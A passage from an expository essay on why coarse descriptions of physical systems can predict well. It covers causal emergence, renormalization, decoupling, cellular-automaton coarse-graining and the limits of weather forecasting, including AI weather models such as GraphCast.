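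In a four-state version of Hoel's example, three of the states each lead to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always leads to itself. If all four are equally likely at the start, they are also equally likely at the next step, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the starting state reduces this to $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits in three cases out of four and to zero in the other, or 1.189 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, 0.811 bits. Merging the first three states gives a two-state system in which each state always leads to itself, and its effective information is 1 bit. If there were more states in the noisy group, the effective information of the unmerged system would fall towards zero, while that of the merged system would stay at 1 bit. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code, which sends a reliable message through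 a noisy channel by ignoring differences that the noise would scramble.

However, the microscopic calculation starts the system in the fourth state a quarter of the time, while the macroscopic one does so half the time. Both score 0.811 if they start it there a quarter of the time and 1 if they start it there half the time, so the whole gain comes from the change in starting frequencies. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) accept computer scientist Scott Aaronson's closely related point that effective information is no higher at the macroscale if the starting frequencies are those observed in the system. They reply that many other measures of causation do rise there.

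In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) mainly criticize the equal starting frequencies, because the investigator adds them and they may have nothing to do with the system. They also show that maximizing the measure can mean merging states with different effects. In one three-state system, merging the first two states raises the score from 0.6787 to 0.6788, although one leads to the third state with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.1. What happens after someone puts the system into the merged state therefore depends on how they do it. They compare this to total cholesterol. If its two components have opposite effects on the heart, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until someone specifies which component to raise.

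Another of their examples shows the reverse problem, in which effective information leads to rejecting a closed grouping rather than selecting one that leaks. The rows of its transition matrix are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first two states both lead to the third with probability 0.5, so merging them passes Kemeny and Snell's test, and the merged description is valid for forecasts any number of steps ahead. Effective information is higher for the merged description when forecasting one step ahead, but at two steps it is higher when all three states are kept apart (0.0524 against 0.0488).

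Hoel has since revised the theory. Hoel's announcement, *Now published*, concedes that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws", particularly in effective information. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces it with a score that adds two quantities and subtracts 1. *Determinism* is high when each state has a predictable effect, and *specificity* is high when different states have different effects. With $n$ states,

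$$\text{score} = \left(1 - \frac{H(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})}{\log_2 n}\right) + \frac{H(\text{effect})}{\log_2 n} - 1$$

This equals effective information divided by $\log_2 n$. In the four-state example, the microscopic description scores 0.406 and the macroscopic one scores 1. The gain no longer depends on changing the starting frequencies, since the macroscopic description still scores 0.811 if both descriptions start in the fourth state a quarter of the time. But the gain now depends on dividing by $\log_2 n$, because a two-state description has to convey only one bit to score 1, while a four-state description has to convey two.

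The revision also discards coarse descriptions that don't behave like the underlying system, which should rule out leaky mergers like the one in Eberhardt and Lee's first example. It measures what each scale adds to the score along a path from the finest description to the coarsest, instead of picking a single best scale as before. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend this to all possible paths. In one six-state system, the full description scores 0.63, a well-chosen grouping into pairs scores 0.84, and another grouping with the same number of states scores 0.13. In a five-state system with 52 possible coarse-grainings, only five add to the score.

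Hoel objects that closure shows only that a coarse description is valid, not that it contributes anything to how the system works. Hoel's example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. Knowing the state of every particle in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but that exact arrangement of particles wasn't necessary for it, because many others would have produced the same reading. Hoel may be right about causation, but a bounded agent that can't track the particles needs only a temperature that predicts the reading well, whether or not temperature has causal powers that the particles lack.

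Such a summary is hard to find. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Jansma and Hoel also assume that the microscopic probabilities are fully known. Rosas and colleagues say their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems because the ε-machines may be too big to estimate.

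## Why does the physical world have levels at which detail drops out?

Carnot, Clausius and Kelvin worked out the laws of thermodynamics well before Boltzmann explained them in terms of molecules, as the philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks points out in *Levels of Explanation* (2024), a collection edited by Robertson and Wilson. This was possible because temperature, pressure and volume can be predicted from one another without molecular detail. The networks and small Markov chains in the last section had closed levels because somebody designed them that way, but nobody designed a gas, so there must be another reason its details drop out.

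### Averaging over many parts

Suppose that $N$ quantities vary independently, each with a typical deviation $\sigma$ from its mean. The squares of the deviations add up, so their total typically deviates by $\sqrt{N}\,\sigma$. Dividing by $N$ gives the typical deviation of the average:

$$\text{deviation of the average} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A litre of air at room temperature contains about $N = 2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of its container, the number in the left half typically differs from $N/2$ by $\sqrt{N}/2$, or about 80 billion, which is six parts in a trillion of the expected number. With 40 molecules, the typical deviation is about 3 out of 20, or 16 per cent. A cube of air ten nanometres wide contains about 25 molecules on average, and that number fluctuates by around 20 per cent, so density is a poor guide to what happens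 at that scale.

This depends heavily on the quantities being independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never falls below a tenth of $\sigma$, however many quantities there are. The average behavior of a thousand cattle that take fright together is no steadier than that of a few cattle that react independently.

A level needs a rule for how the average changes, as well as a steady average. In the same collection, the philosopher Michael Strevens explains how such rules can arise when low-level events "cancel out". The position of one fox relative to one rabbit can decide whether the rabbit lives, yet ecologists predict populations without tracking positions. Strevens compares hunting to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a patch of ground that may or may not contain a rabbit. More rabbits mean more winning balls, and more foxes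 mean more draws, so the expected number of kills is proportional to the number of foxes times the number of rabbits. Individual luck mostly cancels out in a large population.

Strevens gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient for detail to drop out: many small events drive the coarse quantity, the probability of each event depends only on coarse quantities or fixed features of the system, and the events are at least roughly independent. The last condition looks doubtful for animals that constantly chase and avoid one another. Strevens replies that things can affect each other without being correlated. If two tossed coins collide in mid-air, each may change how the other lands, but under a wide range of conditions, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict the other.

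Sensitivity to tiny details can even help those details cancel out, because it shuffles which animals end up near danger, but it isn't sufficient. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, one five-cell pattern takes 1,103 generations to settle, and changing a single cell can alter the outcome even at the coarsest level of description. Strevens admits that the argument for randomness in ecosystems is "far from deductive". The success of population models is better evidence that the details do cancel out.

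### Removing detail one scale at a time

When neighbouring parts influence one another, the simple formula for averages no longer applies. The *renormalization group* is a method for such cases that removes the finest detail, finds a rule for what remains, and repeats.

The simplest example is a row of "spins", tiny magnets that each point up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). This is the one-dimensional *Ising model*. Neighbours tend to point the same way, and the coupling $K$ measures how strong this tendency is compared with the random jostling of heat. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to

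$$e^{K(s_1 s_2 + s_2 s_3 + s_3 s_4 + \dots)}$$

Now suppose an observer can see only every other spin. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) and Levy's *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) both give the following calculation.

1. Take a hidden spin $s_2$ between two visible ones, $s_1$ and $s_3$, and add up the terms for its two possible values. The sum is $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree, and 2 if they don't.
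2. Find a direct coupling $K'$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$ that would favour agreement by the same ratio. A direct coupling favours it by $e^{2K'}$, so $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, which gives
$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$$
3. Treat the visible spins as a new chain with coupling $K'$, and repeat.

No approximation is involved. The visible spins behave exactly like a chain of the original kind with a weaker coupling.

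| Rounds of removal | Spins still visible | Coupling, starting from 1 | Coupling, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.663 | 1.654 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.350 | 1.308 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.114 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.000 | 0.320 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two chains look very different at the scale of individual spins, but at a large enough scale both look like a row of independent coin tosses. The original coupling affects only how large that scale has to be.

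On a two-dimensional grid, each hidden spin has four visible neighbours, and removing it creates new links among them. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) shows that one round of removals doubles the number of couplings. Physicists therefore have to approximate. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested grouping the spins into blocks and treating each block as one large spin. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) explains that the blocks then follow the same kind of law as the original spins, but with a different temperature and coupling.

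As the rounds of coarse-graining continue, some combinations of couplings grow and others shrink. Physicists call the growing ones *relevant* and the shrinking ones *irrelevant*. The two-dimensional Ising model, for example, has just two relevant combinations, which correspond to temperature and an outside magnetic field. Materials that differ only in irrelevant ways end up with the same large-scale description, a result called *universality*. Near a critical point, where fluctuations are large at every scale and simple averaging fails, the same description covers magnets, liquids turning to gas and pairs of liquids separating, even though their molecules have very little in common.

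### Heavy particles and everyday energies

Particle physics has a similar result, the decoupling theorem of Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone. *Chiral Symmetries in the Standard Model of Particle Physics and its Extensions* (2026) explains that, under this theorem, a heavy particle can affect low-energy processes in two ways. It can change the values of constants in the low-energy *effective theory*, which is a theory that holds only within some range of energies. It can also have effects that shrink as powers of $E/M$, where $E$ is the energy of the process and $M$ is the particle's mass expressed as an energy.

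*Higgs Effective Field Theories* (2016) gives the example of Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive beta decay. Fermi treated the decay as happening at a single point, although it actually goes through a W boson. A typical decay releases an energy $E$ of about a million electronvolts, and the W boson's mass $M$ is equivalent to about 80 billion electronvolts. Leaving out the boson causes an error of order $(E/M)^2$, or about two parts in ten billion.

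Heavier particles can have large effects on the constants, but physicists don't need to trace those effects. They can measure the electron's charge, for example, without knowing which heavier particles contribute to it. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* notes that this is how physicists could discover the quantum theory of electricity and light without knowing the larger theory that now contains it.

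The theorem has exceptions. According to the same work, the top quark does not decouple from the weak interaction, because the bottom quark must have a partner in the theory. The Higgs boson's mass is a disputed case. In the usual account, quantum corrections make it depend on the heaviest scales in the theory, but *Renormalization, Decoupling and the Hierarchy Problem* (2024) argues that heavy particles' effects on it are suppressed too. Chemists can ignore the dispute because these scales affect chemistry only through constants that chemists can measure.

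Decoupling explains why detail drops out when two scales are far apart, but not why the scales are far apart. For example, it doesn't explain why the W boson's rest energy is so much larger than the energies of chemistry.

### Why most microscopic parameters stop mattering

Suppose that particles hop along a line of sites. Under one rule, each particle moves one site left or right with equal probability. Under another, it stays put three times out of four and otherwise jumps two sites left or right, again with equal probability. A single step is enough to tell the rules apart. But after 100 steps, 72.9 per cent of particles under the first rule are within ten sites of where they started, compared with 73.0 per cent under the second. The results are so close because the rules have the same average movement and the same spread per step, and after many steps almost no other detail of the rules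 affects how the particles are distributed.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this effect in a model with seven parameters, one for each distance a particle could hop (up to three sites either way, or none). They used *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the observations change when someone adjusts the parameters:

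$$g_{\mu\nu} = -\sum_{x} P_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial^2 \log P_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta^\mu\,\partial\theta^\nu}$$

Each eigenvalue of this matrix belongs to a combination of parameters. The larger the eigenvalue, the easier the combination is to infer from the observations and the more it matters for predicting them. After one step, all seven eigenvalues were equal, so every parameter mattered equally. After more steps, they spread out over many orders of magnitude. Without overall drift, Machta and colleagues' formula for long times gives the following changes.

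| What the combination controls | Growth with time $t$ | Effect of waiting 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | $t^{3/2}$ | 1,000 times larger |
| Drift | $t^{1/2}$ | 10 times larger |
| Rate of spreading | $t^{-1/2}$ | 10 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness | $t^{-3/2}$ | 1,000 times smaller |
| Weight of the tails | $t^{-5/2}$ | 100,000 times smaller |

The standard equation for diffusion contains only the quantities in the first three rows. Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 13-parameter Ising model on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical point. As they observed fewer and fewer spins, the eigenvalues for temperature and magnetic field barely shrank, while the others kept falling. These two are also the relevant combinations in the renormalization group, so the eigenvalue analysis agrees with that method.

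In both models, a strong ranking of this kind appeared only when the observations were coarse, not when they included every microscopic detail. This is convenient for a bounded agent, which has only coarse observations anyway, but the agent can't infer the microscopic details from them. Machta and colleagues note, for example, that nobody could learn the bond angle of a water molecule by watching something diffuse through water.

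Similar rankings appear in models of cells and other systems that have no clear gap between scales. A few combinations of parameters still control the collective behaviour of these systems, but there may be no systematic way to derive a simpler model. A system with few important parameters can also have many things to keep track of. *Invariance before structure* (2026) describes this as the difference between compressing parameters and compressing states. For example, predicting how the planets will move requires knowing where they are now, even if the law of gravity is known exactly.

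### Interchangeable parts

Symmetry can reduce the number of things to track. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, considers transformations that rearrange a system's microstates, such as swapping two molecules. A transformation $g$ is a symmetry of a Markov chain if applying it to both the present and the next state leaves the probability unchanged:

$$P(g \cdot x_{t+1} \mid g \cdot x_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$$

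Two microstates can be grouped together whenever some symmetry turns one into the other. Rosas proves that the resulting summary is informationally closed. If $g$ turns state $x$ into state $y$, it also maps each transition from $x$ into another group to an equally likely transition from $y$ into that group. The two states therefore have the same total probability of moving there, as Kemeny and Snell's test requires.

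The theorem also produces nested levels. In the Ehrenfest gas, swapping any two molecules doesn't change the dynamics, so the number in the left chamber is closed. Suppose that half of the 40 molecules are red and half are blue, and that we consider only swaps between molecules of the same colour. The number of each colour on the left is then a finer closed summary, with 441 possible values instead of 41. The total number on the left is closed relative to this summary as well as to the microstates.

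Tracking only the count takes far less computation. Rosas considers an observer who gets a noisy reading of each molecule's position and updates a probability for every microstate. One update would take a supercomputer about 14 days for 40 molecules and about 40,000 years for 50. Updating probabilities for the count alone would take a few femtoseconds. But the count of noisy readings contains slightly less information about the true count than the full set of readings does.

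Rosas also tested a network of 400 artificial neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. A summary of which letter the network was approaching, regardless of the letter's orientation, predicted its own state 250 steps later much better than arbitrary summaries of the same size did.

Symmetry guarantees a closed level, but closed levels can exist without it. In the three-state example from the last section, A1 is more likely to persist than A2, so swapping them changes the dynamics, yet they still pass the test for merging. Symmetry also explains closed levels in gases better than in ecosystems, because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, while foxes differ in age, health and skill.

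### Systems that correct for disturbances

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. They need to know only that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can drive and knows the city, and not where the journey starts. If a road were closed, the friend would take a different route to the same airport.

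A commenter on the essay pointed out that a thermostat does the same thing. Suppose a room would be at 10°C without heating, and the heater adds 19 degrees for each degree the room falls short of 20°C. The room settles at 19.5°C. If a cold snap lowers the unheated temperature to 0°C, the room settles at 19°C, so the heater offsets 95 per cent of the change. We can therefore largely ignore the weather if we want to know the room's temperature, but not if we want to know what the heater is doing.

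Another commenter objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, and gravity isn't intelligent. This shows that a predictable end doesn't prove that anything is pursuing a goal. But the objection doesn't weaken the case for control as a source of regularity, since paths can converge for more than one reason.

Goal-seeking systems can add new predictable levels to the world through control, but they need some predictable levels to work with first. The driver can correct for a closed road, for example, only because streets stay where they are and the car responds reliably to the steering wheel.

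### Why is there anything except physics?

In 1997, the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why sciences such as economics and biology find stable patterns when everything they study consists of a "buzzing, blooming confusion" of microscopic interactions. The stock market ran on ticker tape in the 1920s and runs on algorithms today, yet economists find regularities that apply to both periods. Fodor said he had no idea why. In an earlier paper, he suggested that such patterns may simply be part of how the world is put together. The philosopher Barry Loewer objects that if the laws of physics already bring about every physical event, separate basic laws of economics are redundant.

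Strevens argues that detail drops out because the disorder at the lower level cancels out. Its weakness is that this explanation applies only where the conditions for cancelling hold, and Strevens expects other cases to need other explanations.

Harjit Bhogal, also writing in Robertson and Wilson's collection, objects more generally to answers that start from physics. If a coin lands heads 100 times, explaining the mechanics of each toss separately would leave the run looking like a coincidence, but learning that the coin is weighted would explain it. Bhogal argues that explaining each regularity separately likewise doesn't explain why there are so many, and adds that renormalization has worked for very few of them. Bhogal allows that a shared explanation might do better. Averaging could plausibly be part of one, because it applies to gases, coin tosses and rabbits alike.

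Loewer and Bhogal both approach the question by asking what makes a property worth naming. In Loewer's account, the laws and the properties they mention are fixed together by whichever description of the world best combines simplicity with information. Bhogal instead picks out clusters of properties that explain one another, such as price, demand and preference. Properties can be defined in endlessly many ways, so some are likely to form such clusters in almost any world. It is therefore no surprise that the properties scientists use obey regularities, since that is why scientists use them.

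Bhogal considers the objection that this makes regularities too easy to come by, and replies that no coarse property is special in advance. People became interested in genes, for instance, only because of what genes explain. That may answer Fodor, but an agent with limited resources must also be able to observe a property and calculate with it. In a world like the output of a cipher, some extremely complicated property might follow a simple law that no agent could ever find. Averages, drift rates and molecule counts are useful because an agent can easily estimate them from coarse observations. We still need the physics to explain why quantities that are this easy to estimate obey laws.

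## Where does prediction from a coarse description work, and where does it fail?

Averages are easy to predict when the details beneath them cancel out, but some processes seem to allow no shortcuts. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running the process itself. Predicting the state of such a system after a million steps takes about as much computation as running every step. Wolfram thinks that many natural systems are like this, and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model. If he is right, an agent much smaller than its world would seem to have little hope of predicting it.

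Much of Wolfram's evidence comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow the same simple rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ of these *elementary* rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

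Under rule 128, a cell will be 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. Every run of 1s therefore loses a cell from each end at each step, so we can predict that a run of 1,000 cells will be down to 200 after 400 steps without working through the steps. Other rules produce patterns that look random, or structures that travel along the row and collide. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of these rules are irreducible.

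### Coarse-graining a row of cells

Irreducibility is about the exact value of every cell, and people rarely want that much detail. In their 2004 letter *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a summary of the row might be predictable even when the row itself isn't, and they searched for such summaries.

1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells.
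2. Take every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for $N$ steps, and record what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a *projection*, which replaces each block with a single symbol. Some blocks must share a symbol, so this step loses detail.
4. Check whether sets of three blocks with the same symbols always produce middle blocks with the same symbol. If they do, the symbols have a rule of their own. If they don't, try another projection or another block size.

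Write $f$ for one step of the original rule, $g$ for one step of the new rule and $P$ for the projection. The requirement is that, for every starting row $a$,

$$P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a))$$

A level is closed when evolving the row and then projecting it gives the same result as projecting the row and then evolving the projection. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this condition to hold exactly.

Rule 128 is simple enough to work out by hand. In this example, the projection turns the two-cell block 11 into 1 and every other two-cell block into 0, and all cells beyond the ends of the row are 0.

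| | Cells, in blocks of two | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 01 11 11 11 11 10 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| After two steps | 00 01 11 11 10 00 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 |

Applying rule 128 once to the first projection, 0 1 1 1 1 0, also gives 0 0 1 1 0 0. The two results match for any starting row. After two steps, a cell is 1 only if it and the two cells on each side of it were 1 at the start. So both cells in a block are 1 only if all six cells in that block and its two neighbouring blocks were 1, meaning all three blocks projected to 1. The coarse row therefore also follows rule 128, with half as many cells and half as many steps.

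Prediction fails under a slightly different projection, in which a block becomes 1 if it contains at least one 1. The blocks 11 11 10 and the blocks 10 10 10 then both project to 1 1 1. But two steps later the middle block is 10 in the first case and 00 in the second. The same three symbols can therefore lead to either 1 or 0, so no rule can determine the result from the symbols alone.

### What happened to the 256 rules

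Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working summary for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules that look random. For blocks of two, three and four cells, they tried every projection onto two symbols. They couldn't do the same for blocks of five, because the number of useful candidates rises from 65,534 for blocks of four to about 4.3 billion. They also used a second method that starts by merging two kinds of block and merges more only when the check fails. This method produces summaries with more symbols, and it let them try larger blocks.

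The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 swapped. Rule 154 isn't one of the complicated rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that summaries of these rules exist and their computers were too slow to find them, but they didn't know. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2005), they argue that the chance of finding a summary approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

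Rule 146 can produce a random-looking row that has an orderly summary. If the row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a projection turns 111 into 1 and every other block into 0, the summary follows rule 128. Three 1s in a row can arise under rule 146 only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, so long runs of 1s shrink steadily regardless of the rest of the row. Replacing one non-111 block with another can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area for as long as the rule runs, but it never changes the summary.

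Rule 110 is the hardest test because it is a universal computer, which means that with the right starting row it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. It is also the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible. One of the two kinds of summary they found for it merges blocks whose differences have no lasting effect. With blocks of six cells, this reduces the 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols. With blocks of 12, it reduces 4,096 to 2,965, but identifying one of those symbols still takes 11.5 bits, compared with 12 for the original block.

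The other kind of summary is much shorter. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If a projection turns 01010 into 1 and every other block of five into 0, the coarse row is all 0s from the first coarse step onward. This prediction is correct even though the system is irreducible, but it probably has little use.

### Do these summaries keep anything worth knowing?

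Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that the prediction for rule 110 is trivial. The summary of rule 146 has a milder form of the same problem. If the starting row is random, the chance that a block is 111 after one coarse step is one in 512, because nine cells in a row must have started as 1s. After two coarse steps, the chance is one in 32,768. The summary is soon almost all 0s, while the full row still looks random.

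They reply that more interesting cases can exist. Imagine a row in which each cell holds both a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. The whole system is irreducible because the letters are, but anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. This proves the point in principle, but the letters and digits never affect each other, so the example is really two separate systems that share a row.

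Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, has a summary that might be useful. In the model, 1 is a car, 0 is an empty stretch of road, and a car moves forward whenever the space ahead is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the road into blocks of two cells and recorded only the number of cars in each block. Those counts follow their own rule, and they show where the traffic jams are and how they move. But rule 184 is much simpler than rule 110, and it is not very hard to predict even without the summary.

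These experiments show that an irreducible system can have predictable summaries. A given system may still have no useful ones, so an agent has to check case by case.

### How small errors reach the weather map

Irreducibility makes prediction require more computation, but it doesn't remove any information. With leakage, the summary omits detail that decides what happens next, so more computing power won't help. Weather is the most thoroughly studied case. Forecasters can't observe every gust and cloud, and what they miss may eventually affect the whole planet.

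(Not everyone thinks that such details matter much in fluids. Wolfram writes, on Wolfram Science, that most small changes seem to damp out quickly, and that the randomness of a flow therefore can't simply come from the details of how it started.)

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simple mathematical model to study how errors move between scales. Errors in the smallest features spread step by step to larger ones. In the model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. Reducing the initial error couldn't extend these limits.

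This is stranger than ordinary chaos. Suppose that every error doubles each day, however small it is. Cutting the initial error to a thousandth would then make a forecast last ten days longer, and cutting it to a thousandth again would add another ten days. There would be no limit to how far ahead someone could forecast with good enough measurements. But now suppose that errors spread faster among small features than among large ones. For example, an error might take five days to spread from features half the size of the largest ones to the largest, with each step further down taking 63 per cent as long as the step above it. (This is the ratio that turbulence theory gives when small eddies turn over faster than large ones in the usual way.) The total time for an error to climb from an infinitely small scale is then

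$$5 \times (1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

The first ten steps account for nearly all of this. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than a thousandth of the largest scale would extend the forecast by only about three hours. The five-day figure is invented, and the real atmosphere follows this pattern only at scales below about 400 kilometres, but the sum shows how infinitely many steps can take a finite time.

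Tim Palmer and colleagues argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that Lorenz's phrase "butterfly effect" referred to this absolute limit, not merely to sensitivity to the starting state. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that Lorenz's more famous 1963 model can't show this limit because its equations don't describe how motions at different scales affect one another.

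Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny errors grow in detailed simulations. The errors first grow very rapidly where there are storms and heavy rain, and within 6 to 12 hours they completely change where the clouds are. Waves and outflowing air then carry the differences away from the storms. The errors then grow within large weather systems, and after about two weeks they affect the largest weather patterns on Earth.

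Today's forecasts mostly skip the early stages, because their initial errors are already large. Selz and Craig report an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main problem only if those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly suggest that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of storms and other regional weather. So small-scale details do affect larger weather patterns, but slowly enough that a forecaster who knows nothing about individual clouds can still do well for a week or more.

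### Forecasting without the fine physics

AI weather models have made this much clearer. Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of fluid flow, while most AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather how one coarse map of the atmosphere turns into the next. One of them, GraphCast, has a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 kilometres at the equator, which is too coarse to represent a single thundercloud. It produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. According to *GraphCast* (2022), it beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

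These models forecast well even though they handle small errors wrongly. Selz and Craig started six AI models from states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and compared them with a physics-based model called ICON. In the most detailed ICON run, with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometres, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Some of the AI models, including Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no such rapid growth. In others, including GraphCast, the differences did grow faster at first, but because of numerical noise. In two of the models this faster growth disappeared completely when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. All of these runs began on the same day in June 2021, so we can't tell from them how much the results vary with the weather.

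*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one, using the same starting date. In all four, the differences between forecasts gradually moved to larger scales, as they should. But one model, with a coarser grid of 1.4 degrees, started with too little variation at a scale of 400 kilometres, and the variation at that scale stayed too low. The other three started with about the maximum possible variation at that scale, so this part of the test couldn't show whether they would have produced it from a tiny error.

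Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer one explanation for both the good forecasts and the missing butterfly effect. AI models train on data that leave out small, fast motions. The models can learn how those motions affect large-scale weather on average, but they don't acquire the rapid error growth that comes with simulating them.

Part of the evidence comes from Pangu-Weather, which has four versions with different time steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues scored each by its *anomaly correlation*, which measures how well the predicted departures from normal conditions match the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. The version with 24-hour steps stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, although its small errors grew much more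 like those in a physics-based model. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to make mistakes, which weakens the comparison.

A second experiment addresses part of that problem. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a toy system with 8 slow variables, which stand for the large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, and trained networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained on every variable at the shortest time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at intervals ten times as long. Networks trained on only the slow variables at the shortest time step mostly failed to reproduce the rapid growth, so short steps alone don't produce it.

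Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained AI models to run the weather backwards. A model with a one-degree grid could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days back, and forecast it up to 9.1 days ahead. Reconstructing past weather this way ought to be practically impossible, because reversing friction makes small errors grow very quickly. The coarse weather that the model had learned was evidently much easier to reverse than the real atmosphere.

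A full description predicts at least as well as any summary of it if the agent knows the description and its rule exactly. An agent that learns from limited data will get some details wrong, and if those errors grow quickly, it may predict better by leaving those details out.

### Is two weeks really the limit?

The two-week figure is less certain than its fame suggests. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace it to scientists extrapolating from a 1966 report, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guaranteeing that predictability decays "says nothing about the rate of decay". Later simulations gave limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Selz and Craig's runs of ICON gave 12 to 13 days, though the number depends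 on how much error someone will accept.

Vonich and Hakim used hindsight to try to forecast beyond the two-week limit. They ran a one-degree version of GraphCast, compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the ten-day error by an average of 86 per cent. In a set of 61 cases with longer forecasts and more precise arithmetic, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. If errors from unseen small scales ruin every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that stays accurate for this long. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

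Another possible explanation is that adjusting the millions of numbers in the starting state might compensate for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting mistakes about the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

Their later work makes this worry more serious. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. A better fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's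 forecast. With this restriction, adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought.

How far ahead weather can be predicted still seems to be an open question. The physics-based simulations include the small-scale error growth that the AI models lack, but they too are imperfect copies of the atmosphere. A real forecaster couldn't make the 27.5-day forecasts, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed.

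### Other ways for detail to get through

Prediction from a coarse description can fail at critical points, where simple averaging doesn't work. For example, when a magnet cools through its critical temperature with no outside field, tiny random differences determine whether it ends up pointing up or down. Physicists can still predict how strong the magnetism will be.

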